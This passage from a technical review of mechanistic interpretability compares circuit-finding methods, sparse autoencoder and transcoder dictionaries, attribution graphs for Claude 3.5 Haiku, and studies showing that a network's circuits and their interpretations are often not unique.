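The results also depend on the search method. Under RelP, the two Gemma models have component gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models have gaps close to zero. RelP's component circuits are less important to the tasks, which leaves less room for a gap. Ablating them reduces accuracy more than ablating random components does, but the difference is only 11% of baseline accuracy, compared with 56% for EAP-IG. The component circuits that the two methods find for the same task have an average overlap of 0.23, which is lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that EAP-IG finds for two different tasks.

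There is some evidence that certain components are specific to addition. Li and Subramani compared the circuits for pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that were in one circuit but not the other. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

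Heavy overlap between circuits could also reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the method. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. Of the three shared heads, one mostly attends to the marker that opens the text, and the other two attend to whichever words the current task depends on. Li and Subramani suggest that such general-purpose parts might help a model to generalise, in which case the shared core would be worth studying in its own right. Earlier researchers had found that related tasks share components and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. For instance, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for identifying object colours. But Li and Subramani found extensive sharing even between addition and science questions, so shared components are weak evidence that two tasks use the same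 algorithm.

### Learned features as the third option

Li and Subramani tested learned features on Gemma-2-2B, using a public set of sparse autoencoders called Gemma Scope. The features were about as specific as neurons, with an average gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy compared with 29.7%. They were only somewhat more stable, with mean reuse of 17.3% compared with 9.4%. Most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Features were much less stable than components, whose reuse was at least 91% on every task.

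The "Mary" task helps explain why specific units tend to be unstable. A Name Mover head copies whichever name it attends to, so it can appear in the circuit whether the answer is "Mary" or "Susan". A feature that responds to only one of those names matters on few prompts, so a list of recurring units leaves it out. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

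Neurons also fail as units of explanation on this task, since ablating the recurring ones does not affect accuracy. The search covered only neurons in MLP blocks, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, so even a perfect search could not have found a Name Mover head.

The best argument for learned features in this experiment is that their circuits are smaller. An average feature circuit had 226 members and an average neuron circuit 2,242, yet ablating either damaged the task and spared other tasks to a similar extent. A person could read through 226 labelled features in an afternoon. Features can also reveal distinctions that larger units hide, as in the earlier finding that Name Movers in GPT-2 small find "Mary" by a different route when the name follows "and".

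The comparison of sizes is not quite even, though. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of all neurons in the model, about 24,000 per prompt, but only the top 10% of the features whose activity differed between the original and altered prompts, roughly 1,100 to 3,100. Much of the tenfold difference was therefore present before they checked which units recurred. The features also describe the residual stream, which contains the output of attention heads as well as MLP blocks, so ablating one feature may remove more than ablating one neuron. Li and Subramani also cite a recent study that found neuron circuits just as sparse as feature circuits.

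They tested only one small model, on tasks with short answers, and suggest that larger models may have room for circuits that are both stable and specific. Dictionaries four times as large did not help on the three tasks where they tried them. Reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition.

### Whether a dictionary can be complete and atomic

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, and the features change with it. Earlier researchers found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. One might hope that a large enough dictionary would end the splitting and leave the features that the model really uses.

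Researchers would not have to choose between units if a canonical set existed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write that such a set would be unique, so no other set would do as well; complete, so it would leave nothing out; and atomic, so none of its units could be broken down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They then inserted features from one dictionary into the next smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the added feature duplicates it. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they treated a feature as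 new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. They had first checked that such features tended to improve the reconstruction.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them, which responds to the phrase "make sure", has no counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest. Where that phrase occurs, the smallest dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises by only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smallest dictionary is therefore incomplete, as were the other small ones that Leask and colleagues compared with larger ones. Stitching can only show that a dictionary is incomplete compared with a larger one, so it can't show that the largest is complete. But the average error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 features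 to 1.14 with 98,304.

A larger dictionary can contain new features, finer versions of old ones, and features that seem to combine several from the smaller dictionary. The loss function can encourage these combinations. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. If each has strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the penalty in the loss is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with room for nine features can instead have one for every combination. The "blue square" feature then points halfway between "blue" and "square" and needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so training favours the nine combinations, even though the model uses six properties.

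Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder learned to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four at a time. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The 2,304 directions closely resembled those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder of similar size. When the researchers replaced them with the nearest ordinary features and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

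They also checked whether the breakdowns made sense by giving a language model descriptions of the smaller features and asking it to choose the matching large feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdowns account for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, and the other 45% may contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. They also don't settle whether the model treats "Einstein" as one thing, because a direction can be a sum of others and still have its own effect on later layers.

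Leask and colleagues argue that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to find canonical units, though they leave open whether such units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, which amounts to treating the unit as a hypothesis. If they are right, a feature-level circuit depends on dictionary size much as the component and neuron circuits depend on the kind of unit.

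### Dictionaries with random parts

Leask and colleagues assume that features capture something real about the model, even if no list of them is final. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the usual tests can show that features do so.

The first experiment used artificial data, so the true features were known. Each data point was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions far more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder, each trained with the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, all explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for every input, recovered 43%. The uneven frequencies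 help explain how the other three could reconstruct the data well with so few correct features, since the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all the activity.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three deliberately weakened versions. In the first, the feature directions were random and fixed during training. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, were random and fixed. If the standard tests detect real features, the ordinary autoencoders should score much higher than the weakened ones.

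The table gives results for one common design on Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts a property such as a text's sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing tests whether swapping features can change one fact without disturbing others, for instance changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
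|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The version with directions kept near random was also nearly as interpretable as the ordinary one. A language model that had read descriptions of the features was right 88% of the time about which passages would activate them, compared with 90% for ordinary features. This casts some doubt on the 73% result in the meta-autoencoder test, which also relied on a language model matching descriptions and had no comparison with random directions.

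Korznikov and colleagues say that the handicapped versions "match" ordinary sparse autoencoders, but this is true only if one takes the best of the three on each test, because no single version does well on everything. Across 30 comparisons covering two models and several layers and designs, ordinary training was significantly better in all 30 on reconstruction, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. Because each version had only three training runs, some real differences may also have gone undetected.

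The strongest of the three is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen target. A stricter limit of 0.95 caps the similarity to the target at about 0.3. Under that limit, the probing score fell to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681, so the scores depend slightly on learned directions. All three versions also learn either when features should be active or which directions they should have.

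Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders. Still, a dictionary may score well on probing because, with 73,728 features to choose from, some will track almost any property by chance. A circuit built from features with convincing names therefore needs evidence beyond the names. Li and Subramani provide better evidence by measuring the damage that ablation does to one task and not to others, although nobody has yet run that experiment with a partly random dictionary.

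### Matching units to concepts

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the field has accumulated tests without first deciding what a dictionary is for. They propose that features should serve as atomic interpretable units, to which a researcher can assign credit for an output without breaking them down further. Words cannot serve as such units. In a syllogism about Socrates, the word "Socrates" is at once a name, the subject of a premise and a placeholder in an argument, so crediting the word does not show which of these the model used.

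They derive five requirements from this purpose. Each feature should stand for one concept, each concept should have only one feature, no concept should lack a feature, no feature should go unused, and only a few features should be active at a time. The last requirement is needed because nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms, however clear each term is.

Zhang and Wang then examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders, focusing on dominant features, which contribute the largest share of the total activity. They gave a language model a description of a feature and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly they would activate that feature. The model got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, while guessing would give about 17%. The difference is small and did not appear in two of the seven designs, including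 the one that Li and Subramani used. It is still a disadvantage for anyone building circuits, since dominant features are the most likely to appear in them. Zhang and Wang also counted each feature's near-duplicates, meaning other features whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In the typical dictionary, the most dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as active features overall.

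One such pair, from a dictionary for the model Pythia-160M, consists of a feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens respectively and coincided on only 7, so anyone reading the passages would give them different names. Yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the same test word, by 0.56 and 0.61. They regard the pair as one unit that the dictionary has split by context.

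Whether it is one unit or two depends on the list of concepts that the features are supposed to match. The second feature is redundant for explaining how the model handles determiners, the class of words that includes both "the" and "whose", but a researcher studying how the model handles possession needs the distinction. Zhang and Wang accept that their test for one concept per feature only makes sense once a researcher has fixed the concepts and their level of detail, and that nobody has a full list of either the concepts or the matching features for a language model.

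## Substitute models and the part left unexplained

No dictionary of features reproduces a layer's activity exactly, so anyone who builds a circuit out of features has to decide what to do with the remainder. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replace part of a model with a more readable substitute, then draw an attribution graph, which traces one output on one prompt back to the words of that prompt. They represent the remainder separately in the graph.

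### Building an attribution graph

The substitute is a kind of transcoder, a network that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used to follow circuits through MLP blocks. A sparse autoencoder copies an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, again with only a few active features. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output in layer $\ell$ is

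$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k ,$$

where $a_k$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W_{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions in which they write to layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features. An average of 235 are active on each token, and the reconstruction error is 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error is 11.5%. This step brings the work of the MLP blocks into the explanation, in terms that people can label. The neurons drop out of it.

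If the substitute runs by itself, an error in one layer distorts the input to the next. On a varied set of prompts, the substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.)

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They measure the transcoder's error at every layer and token position and add it back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze each head's attention pattern, meaning the weights it gives to each position, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. All activations then match the original model's on that prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same substitutions to a diffusion model.

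An error node influences later features, so its effects are part of the explanation, but it has no incoming connections and nobody can label it. The attention patterns are also taken as given, so the graph includes the information that a head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended where it did.

With these values frozen, the input to a feature $t$, before the threshold that decides whether it is active, is a plain sum:

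$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

Each term in the sum is an edge of the graph, equal to the strength of an earlier node times a weight. The earlier nodes can be features, words of the prompt or error nodes. The sum is exact for this one prompt.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, using thresholds that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than errors, with pruned nodes counted as errors. On one prompt, a stricter cut-off shrank the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.70.

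They then group features with similar roles by hand and draw a simpler diagram. The diagram often omits parts they consider necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem", and they do not measure how much of the output it accounts for.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The model also seems to use a shortcut that does not depend on the Texas step.

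Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model name something other than a capital. In a more demanding test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

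The swap is good evidence that the Texas step is real, because a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin would not lead us to expect Sacramento. It does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Pushing a feature below zero shows that the feature can change the answer, but does not measure how much it usually contributes.

Some agreement between the tests and the graph is also automatic. The intervention holds the model at altered values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer receive exactly the direct effects the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

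We can use the graph to see which active features led to "Austin" and which words of the prompt they came from, but not why the attention heads moved information from one word rather than another, or whether the model would take the same route for a different city.

An ordinary graph also has no nodes for features that matter because they are off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so to explain why it invents an answer, we need to know what kept those features off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up Michael Batkin, so this explanation, too, needed an explicit contrast.

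Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Explaining where heads attend

For some prompts, freezing the attention patterns hides the whole mechanism. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". This attribution is true but uninformative, because it doesn't explain why the model copied that word.

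Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to answer this. A head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying the residual stream at the position it attends from, $x_q$, with the residual stream at the position it might attend to, $x_k$. If each is a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, the score splits into pairs of features:

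$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{\,q} f_j^{\,k}\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or a remainder}.$$

Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge, so they could see which scores mattered for the answer.

The explanation of "Sally" now has two stages. First, some heads copy "Aunt" onto the token "Sally", because features for a first name there interact with features for a title on the word before. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it matches features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the calculation of these heads' scores, the model stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts.

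The explanation for a multiple-choice answer changed in a similar way. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, and the old graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt. The new analysis found attention heads that attend to whichever option activates a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's response.

Including attention made another part of the explanation worse. Two features several layers apart can interact through a huge number of chains of heads, so Kamath and colleagues placed a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer to break up the chains. They chose this approach because methods that kept the transcoders left larger errors. But without transcoders, effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt being studied. The method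 also explains a head's scores but not its final attention pattern, where a higher score at one position reduces the attention to others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores at other positions, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals between tokens that cause a head to attend where it does. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model so that most attention connections have no effect. On ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attention behind an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in this model than in ordinary GPT-2. The explanation is much shorter, but it describes the retrained model rather than ordinary GPT-2.

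### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations by merging features that recur from layer to layer. On an analogy prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version replaced with features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the longer graph, and that if the original model does this too, the shorter graph hides it.

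*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the write-up of a one-week research sprint, describes a test on a model with a known mechanism. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computed

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer checks that both pairs differ. The researchers then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer.

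Both versions reconstructed the network perfectly. The single-layer version used second-layer features exactly when the answer was true, as the network does. The cross-layer version never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so the version's graph showed one step instead of the network's two.

The researchers blame the training penalty, which depends on the combined length of the directions in which a feature writes. If one feature writes with length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, whereas the lengths for two separate features would add up to 2. Reusing an early feature therefore adds less to the penalty than adding a later one.

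The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way had about the same number in each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, on 45 or 60 prompts (the write-up gives both numbers), nearly all contributions to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer version, but were spread evenly across the layers of the single-layer version. However, cross-layer transcoders are designed to merge repeated features into their earliest layer, which would also shift activity towards the start. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different sources, so they may differ in more than their design.

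The researchers also compared explanations of how Gemma produces the word "sell" in a list of verbs when it recites the MIT software licence. The single-layer graph combined general features for present-tense verbs with a small correction for the memorised text, while the cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". These features seem to play a general role in the model, although the researchers accept that the cross-layer account of this passage could still be right.

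One commenter objected that the licence example might show only that this transcoder missed a feature. The researchers replied that missing intermediate features was their point, and that they were collecting more cases. Another commenter wanted to see the toy transcoder fail on inputs outside its training set, since a wrong circuit matters most when it makes wrong predictions on such inputs. The researchers agreed that this would be interesting but had not tried it.

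They had also suggested penalising each layer's output direction separately, so that reuse would no longer carry a low penalty. A third commenter had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This casts some doubt on the proposed fix and perhaps on the diagnosis, though the trial was informal and covered only one model. Confining transcoders to single layers does not guarantee faithfulness either, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows with a toy network that computes absolute values.

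### When other parts compensate

Interventions on the original model have their own complication, self-repair, in which later parts of the model restore some of the effect of an earlier part that has been removed. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over when researchers ablate the Name Movers.

Suppose part $A$ adds 3 to a logit difference and part $B$ adds 1, but $B$ normally increases its contribution to 3 when $A$ is ablated. The total before ablation is 4. Ablating $A$ lowers it to 3 if $B$ can respond, and to 1 if the researcher holds $B$ at its usual value. The measured effect of $A$ is therefore 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The effect of 1 correctly predicts how the model's output would change without $A$, but it depends as much on $B$ as on $A$, while the effect of 3 measures what $A$ contributes when the model runs normally.

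Kamath and colleagues saw this in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. To stop the copying, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all the model's heads when the other heads' attention patterns could still change, but on fewer than half as many when they froze those patterns. They suspect that some later heads begin to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, but they left a closer study for future work. The measurement is rough and comes from one prompt.

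Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in their interventions as well as in their graphs. MLP blocks after the altered layers can still respond, but attention heads cannot attend to different positions. Their tests may therefore overstate how much losing a feature would impair the intact model. A backup feature that is inactive on the prompt has no node in the graph, so a reader would not know it was there.

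### How much the remainder matters

A local replacement model always reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but this is no evidence that its features explain anything. If a transcoder predicted zero for every MLP block, the error nodes would contain the blocks' entire output, and the match would still be perfect.

A better measure is the replacement score, the share of influence from prompt to output that travels along paths without an error node. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for single-layer ones, although the completeness scores were almost equal at 0.80 and 0.78. Differences in path length could produce this pattern. If every node gets 20% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length, but the share of influence that avoids errors is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ over two steps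 and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ over four. A transcoder that skips steps would therefore have a higher replacement score without making smaller errors.

The unexplained part also depends on training choices. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares ways of dividing 360 active features per token among the layers. Across 100 prompts, the preferred design raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with a per-layer alternative.

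Sometimes the remainder is so large that the graph cannot explain the behaviour being studied. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal to their origin, and the graph does not show how the model recognised the request.

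Even a small remainder would not show that the substitute works the way the original does, because two networks can produce the same activity in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The similarity fell in later layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse even though they reconstruct activity better. Individual links matched reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

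*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes reconstructing each block from replacing the whole model. Its transcoders had reconstruction errors within the range of substitutes made from the model's own neurons, but their final predictions were substantially further from the original model's than those of any neuron-based substitute.

When a graph leaves much of the model's computation unexplained, it is better evidence for particular links than for the explanation as a whole. In the Dallas example, the swap that changed the answer to Sacramento supports the link from Texas to Austin, whatever the error nodes contain. But the model might also reach Austin by another route through those nodes.

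## Several explanations within one boundary

When a researcher changes the prompts, the units or the baseline and gets a different explanation, both explanations may be right, because they answer different questions. But in the three-part model with the mean baseline, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each passed the same test on the same inputs. Those two explanations are rivals, and stating the boundary more carefully would not settle which is correct. (Which units to keep is one of the five decisions, so "the same boundary" here means the same rule for keeping units, even if several lists satisfy it.)

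Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour using the same method but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

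### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit instead of relying on a search algorithm.

They tested two ways of working. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts. The usual standard for the circuit is its error, the share of inputs $X$ on which the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ disagree:

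$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[\,C(x) = M(x)\,].$$

A perfect circuit has zero error when it runs without the rest of the network. To interpret it, the researcher needs a mapping $\tau$ from activations to the values of an algorithm's variables. The mapping is consistent if running the network for a step and then applying $\tau$ gives the same values as applying $\tau$ first and then running the algorithm for a step.

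One neuron can often be interpreted as computing more than one logical function. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and its activation is the number of them that equal 1. If activations above 0.5 count as true, the neuron computes "A or B". If the cut-off is 1.5, it computes "A and B". Each choice of cut-off limits how the next layer can be interpreted, but often leaves more than one option.

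Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, using interchange interventions. They run the algorithm on one input, the base, but set one of its variables to the value it takes on another input, the source. They then make the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly hold the variable, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs match.

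For example, suppose a network has three hidden neurons. The first two, $n_1$ and $n_2$, are both 1 if at least one input is 1, and the third, $n_3$, is the number of inputs that are 1. The network outputs 1 if $n_1 + n_2 - 1.5\,n_3$ is positive.

| Inputs | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

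The candidate algorithm calculates "at least one" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both conditions are true. Suppose $n_1$ holds "at least one" and $n_3$ holds "not both". With (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, "at least one" changes from true to false in the algorithm, so the answer becomes 0. In the network, $n_1$ changes from 1 to 0 and the sum becomes $0 + 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the output is also 0. The algorithm and the network agree on all 16 pairs of base and source, whether the researcher copies $n_1$ or $n_3$, so the accuracy is perfect for both variables. But $n_2$ is identical to $n_1$, so it would pass equally well as the location of "at least one".

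Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the trained XOR network. Their overview diagram lists 25 distinct interpretations with an exact match between activations and logic gates. The text reports an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The two figures presumably count different things, but both are far above one. They also worked from algorithms, testing only two candidates, "at least one, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both fitted the network perfectly, in a combined 159 ways.

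Some of the rival explanations are duplicates. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found that four fitted, with 12 mappings in total. One formula is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". They are logically equivalent and use the same neurons, with true and false swapped in the labels. The other two formulas are related in the same way. Removing the duplicates leaves two algorithms and six mappings, so the test still can't identify a single explanation.

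The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

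Making the network compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations a little, with a drop for each added gate up to four. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

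These are all small networks on simple tasks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ. They add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

A language model has too many circuits to enumerate, but one can search it for rivals. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 with the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". They required each circuit to work with every other connection set to zero, a stricter condition than filling in averages or activations from another prompt. (They call circuits that meet it "sheaves".)

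Their search gives every connection $e$ a trainable score $l_e$, where $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability of keeping it. Training rewards circuits that perform the task with few connections and leave the rest of the model unable to perform it. After finding one circuit $R$, Chen and colleagues add a penalty for using its connections again:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

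where $|E|$ is the number of connections in the model.

This produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, each less than 4% of the model's connections. Both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those found in either. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits were 91–100% accurate and overlapped by 5–11%. Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance. For the name task, the overlap is small but about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share.

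Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side when the model runs normally, but one of their own measurements counts against this. Removing the first circuit lowers the model's accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. This removal leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, along with everything else outside the first circuit. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should still choose the right name. Either the 96 connections it shares with the first circuit are essential, or it works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

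They then repeated the search 20 times. The circuits had over 900 connections on average, but only 20 connections appeared in every circuit without the overlap penalty, and only 11 with it. The researchers take this as evidence that there is no common core. But random circuits of this size would almost never share even one connection across 20 searches, so 11 is a lot. Those 11 connections alone are also more than 90% accurate.

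From them, Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three connections with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The circuit's only connection into the head carries the content it copies and doesn't affect where it attends, so the head probably spreads its attention in much the same way on every prompt. It would then lower the score of "John" twice, once for each occurrence, and that of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the correct answer by a method that plays at most a small part in the intact model.

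Whether the three connections are essential depends on the test and the prompts. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When all three were forbidden, the search found no circuit above 80% for the whole task. But when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names, they found working circuits for each half that avoided all three. As in the mixtures that Rai and colleagues built, part of what looked like one mechanism came from pooling the prompts.

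Other search methods were also unstable. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary, and changing the order changed the circuit. Replacing the names in the prompts changed the circuit found by a method that estimates the importance of all connections at once. A third method's stability depended heavily on the measure of behaviour. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when a circuit only had to get the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

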